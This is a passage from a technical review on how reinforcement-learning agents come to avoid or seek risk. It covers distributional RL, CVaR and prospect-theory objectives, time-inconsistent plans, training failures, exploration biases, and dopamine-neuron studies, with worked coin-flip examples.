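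The match no longer holds if the learner adjusts the probability of each atom separately, and it may not hold when a non-linear network produces the estimates. The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In a 12-by-12 grid world, the cumulative version performed identically to Q-learning with the same random seed, while the version that adjusts each probability separately did better on some seeds and worse on others. With linear features on two simple control tasks, the distributional agents learned more slowly than the ordinary one, partly because their starting estimates did not meet the conditions of the proof. With a neural network, C51 generally did better than DQN, though both reached the same final performance.

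So the benefit seems to come from how a network learns, probably because predicting many things about the return gives its earlier layers more to learn from. This explanation is incomplete. Dabney and colleagues cut IQN down to a single sampled level on each side of the update, which they had thought might bring it close to DQN, but it still scored about three times as high as DQN over the long run. None of this amounts to a preference about risk. Differences in the means are differences in the agent's estimates of the average return, and Lyle and colleagues did not test whether these differences favour safe or risky options.

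Their analysis also leaves out quantile methods, where the average of the estimates can miss the true mean even with a separate entry for each action. For example, a gamble that pays 1 but loses 10,000 one time in 500 has a mean of about −19. QR-DQN on Atari used 200 quantiles, the lowest at a level of 0.25%. The bad outcome occupies only the bottom 0.2% of the distribution, so under the plain quantile loss all 200 estimates settle at 1, and the agent accepts the gamble. With only four quantiles, the agent would value a 5% chance of 100 at 0. An observer could read the first error as recklessness and the second as caution, but both come from the same coarse approximation.

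### Reweighting the quantiles

A different readout can give the same network a risk attitude. Instead of drawing levels evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can draw more of them from the bottom of the range, where the bad outcomes are, or from the top. In symbols, it replaces each level τ with h(τ) for some increasing function h:

value = average of the return at level h(τ), with τ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

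Setting h(τ) = α·τ limits the draws to the worst fraction α of outcomes, which gives CVaR at level α. At α = 0.75, the draws for the coin flip come from levels between 0 and 0.75. Two thirds of them fall below 0.5 and return 0, and the other third return 100, so the agent values the flip at 33.3. It now prefers a sure 40 to the flip, although its estimates have not changed.

The Wang reweighting converts τ to a score on the normal curve, adds a constant, and converts it back. A positive constant makes the agent risk-seeking and a negative one makes it risk-averse. Direct calculation, assuming the network has learned the quantiles exactly, gives these values:

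| Reweighting | 5% chance of 100 | Coin flip for 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 0 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wang, constant 1.5 | 44.2 | 93.3 | 99.9 |
| Prospect-theory curve, 0.71 | 1.0 | 44.0 | 98.4 |

The CVaR agent at α = 0.75 values the coin flip exactly as the two-to-one asymmetric learner does. They differ at the extremes, where the asymmetric learner values the 5% chance at 2.6 and the CVaR agent values it at zero. The asymmetric learner's caution is built into its estimates, so changing it requires learning again, while the distributional agent needs only a new readout h. An experimenter can therefore swap the readout and see whether the agent's choices change.

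The last row uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, with a parameter that other researchers had fitted to human choices. This agent values the 5% chance at only 1, because IQN uses the function to choose which quantile levels to sample, and the function moves the samples away from both ends of the range. Dabney and colleagues note that this setting reduces the influence of the tails. An agent with this "prospect-theory weighting" would therefore neglect the unlikely large gains that people overvalue.

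A stored distribution also allows a more traditional risk attitude, in which the agent applies a curved utility function to each possible return and then averages. This differs from reweighting in how it responds when both payoffs rise by the same amount. With a square-root utility, the coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth a sure 25, which is 25 below its mean, while a flip between 200 and 300 is worth 247.5, only 2.5 below its mean. The CVaR agent at α = 0.75 values both flips at 16.7 below their means, because reweighting changes the quantile levels and not the returns.

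Neither approach can work from mean returns alone. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In their example, one action always returns zero, and another returns a value drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. A model that gets every mean right can predict a certain return of zero for both. This doesn't harm a risk-neutral planner, but a planner that penalises variance should always take the first action, and under this model the two actions look identical. Kastner and colleagues prove that models with correct means are always good enough only for objectives that depend on the mean alone.

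### Six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues tested several reweightings on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. They judged every agent by its average score, so caution helped only if it raised that average. On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse versions scored much higher than the risk-neutral one. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at α = 0.1, scored somewhat lower than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The prospect-theory curve made almost no difference. The risk-seeking version, which they had thought might explore more, scored well below the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games.

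They leave open why the risk-averse agents succeeded, but suggest that risk aversion may serve as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more reward in many games. But if survival raises the average score, an agent that maximized that score perfectly would already try to survive, and no cautious agent could beat it on average. The risk-neutral agent must therefore have learned imperfectly on those two games, or the discounted return it maximized was a poor substitute for the score, and caution may have corrected for one of these faults.

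The experiment also changed more than the readout. The reweighted rule chose the agent's moves and picked the next action in the training targets, so a risk-averse agent gathered experience by playing cautiously and learned the returns of cautious play. Applying such a rule at every step can also make an agent abandon a plan that it preferred at an earlier step. The experiment recorded game scores and offered no choices between safe and risky options, so we can't tell from it how cautious any of the agents became.

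### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Distributional learning is also a theory of how the brain learns about reward. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like a prediction error. If they all shared one expectation, they would all switch from "less" to "more" at the same size of reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recorded single cells in the midbrain of mice and found that the switching point varies (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). Optimistic cells need a larger reward than pessimistic cells do before they fire more. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a modelling paper from 2026, argues that a population of cells encoding only the mean would not show such systematic differences.

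*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in two macaques. The monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different chances of the same reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning and decisions, 41 of the 213 recorded cells carried prediction errors. These cells differed in optimism, and a cell's optimism in one half of the trials predicted its optimism in the other half (correlation 0.44). Cells that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to be more optimistic (correlation 0.41), as the theory requires. In a second task, where the values of four cues kept changing, individual cells learned at different rates from good and bad surprises. Muller and colleagues found no clear evidence of the pattern in two other prefrontal areas, possibly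 because fewer cells there carried prediction errors.

The monkeys' choices in the first task don't show their attitude to risk. They picked the better picture 98% of the time, but the size of the reward never varied, so a cautious animal and a bold one would both do that. The cells don't show it either, because the attitude depends on how other circuits combine their signals. Suppose three groups of cells value the coin flip at 33.3, 50 and 66.7. The animal values the flip at 50 if the rest of the brain averages the groups equally, but at 45.8 if it gives the pessimistic group double weight. Wan (2020), reporting on the dopamine study, mentions as open questions whether the brain might "listen" selectively to one kind of cell and whether this could contribute to impulsive behaviour or depression.

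Later work has begun to intervene on such circuits. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the mouse striatum, which receives dopamine signals and contains two main cell types, D1 and D2. In an account published by Harvard MCB, the researchers propose that D1 cells carry predictions above the mean and D2 cells carry predictions below it. When they raised or lowered the activity of either type, the animals' behaviour changed as their model predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the optimistic and pessimistic signals affect what the animal does. The researchers suggest that the circuit could explain biased choices between safe and risky rewards. Jan Drugowitsch, one of the researchers, said in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How the Brain Gauges Risk and Reward in Decision-Making*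 (2025) that the results still need to be confirmed in humans.

*The Experience-Experience Gap* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2025) provides human evidence on how knowledge of a distribution affects attitudes to risk. Participants sampled from several payoff distributions, estimated what each was worth, and said which they preferred. Their preferences departed from their own estimates in the way prospect theory predicts when the task made the distributions easy to learn, but not when it made them hard to learn. Rosenberg and Eldar's modelling suggests that people can apply a utility function to each outcome if they know the outcomes separately, but not if they have learned only an average. If so, the same person could look risk-averse in one experiment and risk-neutral in another because one task let them learn more about the payoffs.

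## How do CVaR and other risk objectives change what an agent does?

Asymmetric learning rates make an agent cautious even when its objective does not include risk. A designer can also build caution into the objective by training the agent to maximize something other than its average return. The agent's choices then depend on which risk measure the designer picks. In tasks with several steps, they depend just as much on when the agent applies the measure and whether training reaches the behaviour that the objective favours.

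### Four objectives and the coin flip

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of returns, and at α = 0.75 it values the coin flip at 33.3. An equivalent formula uses a threshold b:

CVaR = maximum over b of [ b − (1/α) · average of max(b − Z, 0) ]

Here Z is the return, and max(b − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b. The best b is the return at quantile level α, which is 100 for this flip. The shortfall is 100 for tails and 0 for heads, so the average shortfall is 50 and the CVaR is 100 − 50/0.75 = 33.3. The threshold form is useful for training because an agent can learn to reduce an average shortfall much as it would any other average loss.

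A CVaR agent can look loss-averse. For α above 0.5, it accepts a 50/50 gamble between gaining G and losing L when G exceeds 0.5·L/(α − 0.5). At α = 0.75 this means G > 2L, the same condition as in a loss-aversion model with λ = 2. At α = 0.5 or below, the worst α fraction of outcomes contains only losses, so the agent refuses every such gamble no matter how large G is.

The exponential-utility objective, also called entropic, uses a coefficient k:

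value = −(1/k) · ln( average of e^(−k·Z) )

The term e^(−k·Z) grows quickly as returns fall, so bad returns dominate the average. For a flip between 0 and 100 at k = 0.01, heads contributes 0.368 and tails contributes 1. Their average is 0.684, which makes the flip worth 38.0. As k increases from near zero, the flip's value falls from the mean towards the worst payoff. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that early work on risk in sequential decisions took this approach, and that it is hard to shape the curve to get the desired behaviour. For example, the agent's caution depends on the units of reward. At the same k, a flip between 0 and 200 is worth 56.6, which is less than twice 38.0.

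A spectral risk measure averages the whole distribution, with weights that never increase from worse outcomes to better ones:

value = ∫ φ(u) · (return at quantile level u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) average to 1. CVaR at level α is the spectral risk measure with φ(u) = 1/α for u up to α and 0 above it. Any weighted average of CVaRs is also spectral. For example, an objective that weights the mean and the CVaR at level 0.2 equally gives the flip a value of 0.5·50 + 0.5·0 = 25.

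Spectral measures are coherent, meaning they meet four requirements. Rigter lists these for costs; the versions here are for rewards. First, a gamble that never pays less than another can't be worth less. Second, adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value. Third, doubling every payoff doubles the value. Fourth, two gambles held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. The exponential objective fails the doubling requirement. Subtracting a variance penalty from the mean can violate the first requirement. With a penalty of 0.03 per unit of variance, the coin flip is worth 50 − 0.03·2,500 = −25, so the agent would refuse a free flip even though it could not lose anything by accepting.

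Cumulative prospect theory can serve as an objective as well. Lepel and Barakat write it as

value = ∫ w₊( P(u₊ > z) ) dz − ∫ w₋( P(u₋ > z) ) dz

Both integrals run from zero upward. The terms u₊ and u₋ are the sizes of the value function's gain and loss branches, measured from a reference point x₀, and w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. With x₀ = 0, the coin flip has the same certainty equivalent as before, 37.4. Direct calculation gives these certainty equivalents:

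| Objective | 5% chance of 100 | Coin flip for 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 0 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Exponential, k = 0.01 | 3.2 | 38.0 | 91.8 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 2.5 | 25 | 85 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | 10.0 | 37.4 | 76.9 |

The exponential and prospect-theory agents value the coin flip almost equally, but the prospect-theory agent values the 5% chance at twice its mean, while the exponential agent values it below its mean.

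### Training on prospect theory

Lepel and Barakat train agents on this objective with a policy gradient. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each situation. A policy-gradient method plays many runs and then makes the actions from high-scoring runs more probable. Ordinarily a run's score is its return, but they prove that under prospect theory the score must also depend on how often the agent currently does that well. For a lottery with a single prize, a win scores the prize's subjective value times the slope of the weighting function at the current chance of winning. With a prize of 100 and Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a win scores 29.5 if the agent wins half the time, but 77.7 if it wins only 5% of the time. The slope is also steep near certainty, so the training signal is strongest when a win is rare or nearly guaranteed. The objective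 can have many policies that small changes cannot improve, and their convergence proof guarantees only that the method reaches one of them, not necessarily the best.

The best policy may also have to be random, which is never necessary for an agent that maximizes its average return. Suppose value is linear and w(p) = √p, which inflates every probability between 0 and 1. A sure 70 is worth 70, and the coin flip for 100 or nothing is worth 100·√0.5 = 70.7. If the agent picks each option with probability 0.5, it gets 100 a quarter of the time and at least 70 three quarters of the time. This policy is worth 70·√0.75 + 30·√0.25 = 75.6, more than either option alone. An analyst who fitted a softmax rule to these choices would estimate a low choice sensitivity β, even though the randomness is part of the optimal policy, not error.

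### A plan that the agent abandons

An agent that makes several decisions can apply CVaR in more than one way, and Gagne and Dayan distinguish three. A fixed-level agent applies CVaR at every decision, with the same α, to the distribution of returns still ahead. A precommitted agent applies it once, to the return of the whole run as seen from the start, and sticks to the resulting plan, an approach called static CVaR. A nested agent works backwards from the end, and at each state takes the CVaR of the next states' CVaRs.

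They show the difference in a small decision tree at α = 0.1. At the start, the agent can take a sure −4 or move right. Moving right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. There the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Under both plans, π and π′, the agent moves right at the start. If it reaches B, it takes the sure 0 under π and gambles under π′.

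| Plan | CVaR from the start | CVaR at state B |
|---|---|---|
| π (take the sure 0 at B) | 0 | 0 |
| π′ (gamble at B) | 0.7 | −2 |

From the start, the worst 10% of runs are the runs that reach B. These all end in 0 under π, while under π′ nine tenths of them end in 1 and one tenth in −2, which averages 0.7, so π′ is the better plan. But at B, the worst 10% of the gamble is the −2 alone, so the fixed-level agent prefers the sure 0. It therefore starts on π′ but switches at B and ends up following π, the plan with the lower score at the start.

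The precommitted agent gambles at B, which Gagne and Dayan describe as a change of risk level. Every run that reaches B is already in the worst tenth, so the agent's α rises from 0.1 to 1 there. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, and the gamble's mean of 0.7 is greater than 0. An observer who saw only the choice at B would see no sign of risk aversion, even though the agent's objective is very cautious.

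The nested agent takes the sure 0 at B, as it planned from the start. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same tree with costs in place of rewards. They find that the nested agent follows π over a range of settings that corresponds to every α up to 0.3 here. This consistency is the main reason to use nesting, and they train neural networks on nested spectral measures to achieve it.

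### How nesting compounds caution

Gagne and Dayan then add a remote danger to the tree. Either action at B now has a 10% chance of leading to a state D. D has a 10% chance of leading to a state E, which has a 10% chance of giving a reward of −5. Otherwise D and E give 0. The −5 has a probability of one in 1,000 from B and one in 10,000 from the start, so it barely affects the fixed-level and precommitted agents.

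The nested agent computes values backward from the end. The worst tenth of outcomes at E is the −5, so E is worth −5. The worst tenth at D is the move to E, so D is also worth −5. The same reasoning gives −5 for B and for moving right from the start. The agent therefore takes the sure −4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5.

The effect also appears with ordinary gambles, such as a series of ten coin flips. At α = 0.75, the CVaR of the total is about 435. The nested agent values the ten flips at 333, as does the two-to-one asymmetric learner. The nested agent would therefore accept a sure 400 in place of the flips, while the precommitted agent would refuse it.

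Nesting can also make an agent too optimistic. Suppose a fair coin flip gives 0 on tails and, on heads, a gamble with a 10% chance of −100 and a 90% chance of 100. At α = 0.5, the gamble has a CVaR of 60. Because this is higher than the 0 from tails, the nested calculation drops the heads branch, including its −100 outcomes, and values the whole at 0. But the worst half of all runs includes every −100 and averages −10.

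The exponential objective avoids the conflict if there is no discounting. At k = 0.01 the ten flips are worth 380, whether the agent evaluates them together or one at a time and adds up the values. Lepel and Barakat cite a proof that, among smooth increasing utility curves applied to the total reward, only linear and exponential ones let an agent choose optimally in general without knowing how much reward it has already collected. They show that even the exponential loses this property if the objective also distorts probabilities.

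In Gagne and Dayan's simulated grid, the three agents behave differently at the same level, α = 0.18. Each agent starts in the top left corner. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as others. The precommitted agent heads right from every square, even along the bottom row. The fixed-level agent also starts out to the right, but turns back to leave on the left if it slips down a row. The nested agent leaves on the left immediately. The three behave more alike at much higher or lower levels. They behave identically at α = 1, where all maximize the mean, and in the limit as α approaches 0, where all optimize only the worst case.

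### Why the fixed-level rule optimizes neither objective

The risk-averse IQN agents used the fixed-level rule on Atari games. This rule applies a constant α at every step, as the nested objective does, but Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that in general it reaches neither the nested nor the static optimum. Their counterexamples use coin flips and α = 0.4.

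In the first game, the agent can take a sure 10 or enter a lottery that pays 100 unless two coin flips both come up tails. The lottery pays 0 a quarter of the time, so its CVaR at the 40% level is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.4 · 100 = 37.5, and the fixed-level agent enters. If the first flip comes up tails, the nested agent values the second flip at 0, because tails has a 50% chance and so makes up all of the worst 40% of outcomes. The same is true of the first flip, so the nested agent values the whole lottery at 0 and takes the sure 10.

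In the second game, heads on the first flip pays 100. After tails, the agent can take a sure 10 or flip again for 100 or nothing. The fixed-level agent calculates a CVaR of 0 for the second flip, so it takes the 10. Half of its runs therefore end in 10, which makes its CVaR from the start 10. An agent that always flips again after tails has a CVaR of 37.5 from the start. The fixed-level agent doesn't find this better policy, even though the policy requires no memory.

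Because of this distinction, an experimenter who knows only that an agent was "trained with CVaR at level 0.1" cannot tell whether it will gamble at B, decline to gamble there, or accept a loss of 4 to avoid B altogether.

### Tracking the reward so far

Lim and Malik's fix uses the threshold form of CVaR. The agent starts with a threshold b equal to the α-quantile of its return. After each reward r, it updates b to (b − r)/γ, the amount it still needs, and it always picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below b. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, the α-quantile of the return under plan π′ is 1, and b is still 1 at B because the agent has received no reward. The gamble falls short by 3 with probability 0.1, so its expected shortfall is 0.3. The sure 0 always falls short by 1, so the agent gambles, as it had planned to.

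Lim and Malik tested the threshold method on a task with three decisions. Each decision was between a risky reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Among policies that ignore past rewards, always taking the riskier action is best at any α above about 0.63. The fixed-level rule switches to the safer action at the last decision whenever α is below about 0.83, because it ignores what the agent has already earned. The threshold method had a higher CVaR than the fixed-level rule at every α tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019, and the gap was largest at low α.

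On the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps at α = 0.25, the fixed-level agent did worse than a risk-neutral one on both mean and CVaR. In the IQN experiments, though, a fixed-level agent had a higher average score on Asterix than a risk-neutral one. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change their result. They prove that, under certain conditions, the right answer is a stable point of their update, but they do not prove that learning reaches it.

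Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extend the idea to spectral risk measures. Their agent tracks the reward so far and the accumulated discount. Training alternates between turning the estimated distribution of returns from the start state into a concave utility curve and training a policy to maximize average utility under that curve. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

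In a simulated trading task at α = 0.5, their agent had a CVaR of 0.27 and a fixed-level agent had 0.14. At α = 0.2 the fixed-level agent had a slightly better CVaR, at −0.17 against −0.21, but the difference was comparable to the variation between training runs. Its average return was lower, at 0.40 against 0.56. So the theoretical fault in the fixed-level rule does not always lower CVaR much.

Moghimi and Ku also calculate how an agent's risk level shifts during a run. In one example, the objective puts 70% of its weight on CVaR at level 0.4. After one step, that level becomes 0.5 in a state where the remaining return averages 9.4, and 0.25 in a state where it averages 11. The same objective therefore makes the agent more cautious in some states than in others. If an analyst fitted one λ to choices pooled from both states, the estimate would not accurately describe the agent's caution in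 either state.

A practical drawback of tracking the reward is that in the original version, from a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott, the agent gets no feedback until the end of a run, when it learns its shortfall. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads the feedback over the run by rewarding the agent at each step for the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. Without discounting, an agent that needs 50 and receives rewards of 30, 40 and 20 gets credit for 30, then 20, then nothing. The total credit is a constant minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is the same.

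Muni and colleagues prove that a Q-learning version converges when the tracked amount is rounded to a grid, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. One training run yields policies for every risk level. In a simulated terrain with craters, the agent switched to a longer, safer route as α fell, and at low α its CVaR was higher than a risk-neutral agent's. The experiments used tables of values, so how well the method works with neural networks is still unknown. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold for agents that learn their rewards from human judgments, some of which are corrupted.

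### Training that never sees success

Policy-gradient methods for CVaR usually collect a batch of runs and improve the policy using only the fraction α with the lowest returns. At α = 0.05, a batch of 400 runs leaves 20 to learn from. If the agent discovers a good strategy, the method discards the runs that use it because their returns are high. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this flaw blindness to success in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

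One example is a maze with a goal worth 16 points. The short path passes a post where a guard is present in 20% of runs, and meeting the guard loses the agent 32 points on average. The long path is safe and has the best CVaR. But the method learns only from the worst 5% of runs, and early in training those are the runs that met the guard or never reached the goal. Runs that reach the goal by the long path are never among them, so the method cannot learn to take it.

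Learning can stop if many returns are equally bad. At α = 0.05, a lottery with a prize of 100 has a CVaR of 0 whether the chance of winning is 50% or 90%, so an agent that raises its chance from 50% to 90% gets no learning signal from the improvement. In the maze, as many as 90% of runs under the standard method reached neither the guard nor the goal and had identical returns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent is very unlikely to escape such a plateau. With 400 runs per batch, α = 0.05 and the worst 25% of returns all equal, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

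They propose two remedies. Training starts at α = 1, where every run counts, and lowers α gradually. A sampler also presents difficult conditions, such as an occupied guard post, more often, so that the tail contains more varied experience. With both remedies, the agent found the long path in the maze. The sampler requires some control over the training environment, and an agent that starts with a risk-neutral policy can get stuck on it if the cautious policy is very different.

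*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but reduces any return above a cap C to C. The capped return equals C minus the shortfall below C, so maximizing its average minimizes the average shortfall. Mead and colleagues prove that this gives the CVaR-optimal policy if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. This quantile isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training and uses a minimum cap to avoid plateaus. In a version of the guarded maze, all six training runs with capping found the safe path. A stronger variant of the standard method found it in two of six, and the plain standard method never reached the goal. The minimum cap must be chosen carefully. In the maze, a high one led the agent back to the short path, and in a lunar-landing task Mead and colleagues had to derive it from an already trained risk-neutral agent.

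A designer can also include the mean return in the objective, so that good episodes count as well as bad ones. Moghimi and Ku trained an agent on a windy version of the lunar-landing task, with half the objective's weight on the mean and half on CVaR at 0.2. Its average return was 31.7 and its CVaR at 0.2 was −2.9. An agent trained on CVaR at 0.2 alone did worse on both measures, scoring 22.3 and −13.5, although results varied widely between training runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists wasted samples and blindness to success as limits of the standard CVaR method, and supplements it with gradients of return quantiles.

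These failures can make an agent behave more cautiously than its objective warrants. Mead and colleagues used a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. A single bet has a CVaR at level 0.2 of minus the stake, because the worst fifth of outcomes are all losses. Six bets of one token each have a CVaR of about +0.83 tokens, because about half of the runs in the worst fifth still win four of the six bets. The objective therefore favours some betting, but the agent trained with the standard method learned to bet almost nothing. A loss-aversion model fitted to that agent would give a very large λ, much of it due to failed training.

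## Why do learners that maximize the average still avoid or seek variance?

An agent can also acquire a risk attitude by accident, even if it maximizes the average return, has equal learning rates, and trains without problems. It has to estimate each average from a limited number of tries, and the errors don't always cancel out. An agent that stops trying an option after bad luck never corrects its low estimate, which makes it look risk-averse. An agent that plans around the highest of several noisy estimates overestimates its return, which draws it towards the noisier parts of its environment.

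### Bad luck that the agent never corrects

Suppose an agent can take a sure 40 or flip a coin that pays 100 for heads and 0 for tails. It knows the sure payment and tries the flip once. From then on it picks whichever option has the higher average so far, choosing the flip if they are tied. Half of the agents get tails first. Their average for the flip is 0, so they take the sure 40 every time and never learn that the flip pays 50 on average. The rest keep flipping, but many later get enough tails to pull their average below 40, and then they stop too. By direct calculation, about 75% of agents end up taking the sure 40 for good. If the sure payment is only 25, 54% still settle on it. If it is 50, every agent eventually abandons the flip.

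The opposite error corrects itself, because an agent that overrates the flip keeps flipping, and the new results bring its average down. Denrell and March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

A learner can underestimate an option without dropping it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that takes fewer samples after a bad start. It draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. The expected value of its final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with an average below zero. When the standard deviation is 5, the bias is five times as large.

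The coin flip shows how averaging alone can produce the bias. A learner that gets two heads and then flips ten more times has an expected average of 58.3, because the later flips dilute its early luck. After two tails and one more flip, the expected average is 16.7. After one head and one tail, it is 50. Weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives 43.75, which is 6.25 below the true mean.

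Denrell proves that a learner's estimates are biased downwards for any payoff distribution if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. If the learner takes larger second samples after bad results than after good ones, its estimates are biased upwards. Bayesian learners that start with a correct prior and allow for sample size are right on average. But when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean, which are balanced by the high estimates of a minority.

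A fixed learning rate makes the problem harder to escape, because the estimate for the coin flip never stops fluctuating around 50. Eventually it dips below 40, and an agent that never explores then switches permanently to the sure payment. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, calls this the "Boring Policy Trap". In one of his simulations, a Q-learning agent chose between a lever with mean 1 and standard deviation 7 and another with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It abandoned the better lever at episode 40 and returned only at episode 320, after its estimate for the low-variance lever had fallen. If that lever had always given the same reward, its estimate could not have fallen by chance.

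### A sure zero against a fair bet

Most agents explore, so they occasionally retry an option they have given up on. A common rule is ε-greedy, which picks a random option with probability ε and otherwise the option with the highest average so far. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that this is not enough to make the agent risk-neutral. Its simplest case is a repeated choice between a sure 0 and a bet that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both options have the same mean, but the probability that an ε-greedy agent picks the sure 0 tends to one.

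The agent's choices depend on its net winnings from the bet so far. While this total is positive, the bet looks better than 0, so the agent keeps playing and the total keeps moving. Once the total is negative, the agent plays only when it explores, so the total hardly moves. Haupt and Narayanan describe this as a random walk that spends more time where its variance is lower.

With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent plays the bet in 95% of rounds when it is ahead and 5% when it is behind. Distances in a random walk grow with the square root of the number of moves, so the agent's gains when ahead are typically √(0.95/0.05), or 4.4, times as large as its losses when behind. Because the bet is fair, the total must average zero, so the agent must be behind 4.4 times as often as it is ahead, or about 81% of the time. In the long run, it plays the bet in about 22% of rounds. This falls to 7% at ε = 0.01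 and approaches zero as ε approaches zero.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The exploration rate ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. The agent therefore never stops exploring completely.
- The best option, or one of several tied for best, pays a fixed amount. Haupt and Narayanan set this to 0 for convenience.
- The other options have continuous payoffs, symmetric around their means. The proof also covers the ±1 bet.

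The first condition also guarantees that the agent eventually finds an option with a strictly higher mean. For example, it would learn to prefer the fair bet to a sure loss of 0.01. The agent's certainty equivalent for the bet therefore approaches the bet's mean, and the agent remains risk-averse only when choosing between options with equal means.

This can take a long time, though. Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations with ε equal to 1/t in round t, which gives only about ten exploratory rounds in the first 10,000. In one, the risky option paid between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, yet the agents favoured a sure 0 for a long period. Other simulations relaxed the theorem's conditions. The agents still preferred the sure option when the risky payoffs were skewed. When the safest option was itself slightly random, they also favoured it, but not with a probability approaching one.

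A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. Haupt and Narayanan are concerned that if a group's credit records are more variable, a few early defaults could lead an algorithm to reject the group's members, even when they are as likely to repay as anyone else.

### Two ways to restore neutrality

One correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option, so payoffs from unlikely choices count more. At ε = 0.1, a payoff from the bet is multiplied by 4.47 when the agent is behind and by 1.03 when it is ahead. The total moves less often when the agent is behind, but each move is larger by just enough to make the total vary equally on both sides of zero, and the agent ends up playing the bet half the time.

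Dividing by the full probability, the standard way to remove bias from an estimate, makes the moves too large when the agent is behind, and in simulations it produced a risk-seeking agent. The proof for the square-root version covers only two options with mean zero, one of them certain, and requires exploration to fade more slowly than 1/√t. The square-root version failed in simulations with ε = 1/t, and also when Haupt and Narayanan added a third option that always gave a reward of −1.

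The other correction adds a bonus for unfamiliar options:

score of option a = average payoff of a + ρ · √( ln t / N )

N is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. In round 1,000 with ρ = 2, an option with 10 tries gets a bonus of 1.66, and one with 500 tries gets 0.24. The agent therefore returns to options it abandoned early. Haupt and Narayanan prove that the bonus makes the agent risk-neutral for any number of options if ρ is large enough. In their simulations, the bonus worked with ρ = 2 but not with ρ = 0.02.

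### Why the highest estimate is too high

The second error comes from the maximum in Q-learning's update, which values the next state by its highest estimated action value. If the estimates contain errors, the highest is likely to be one that is too high. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 10 too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 10 too high, so the maximum is 5 too high on average.

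With eight equally good actions and normally distributed errors, the largest error is below x only if all eight are. The probability of this is Φ(x)⁸, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The average of the largest error is therefore

∫ x · 8 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁷ dx = 1.42 standard errors

For two actions the figure is 0.56, and for a hundred it is 2.51.

Suppose a door leads to a room with eight levers, each of which pays 0 or 100 on a coin flip. After 25 tries of each lever, the standard error of each average is 50/√25 = 10, so the best lever appears to be worth about 64. A Q-learning agent would turn down a sure 60 to go through the door, although the room is worth 50. If all eight levers paid exactly 50, the agent would value the room correctly and would take the 60, so it seems to an observer to seek risk.

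The inflation affects the value of actions that lead to the room, not the estimate of any one lever. The same agent can therefore enter a room of noisy levers too often and abandon a noisy lever too quickly when the alternative is a sure payment.

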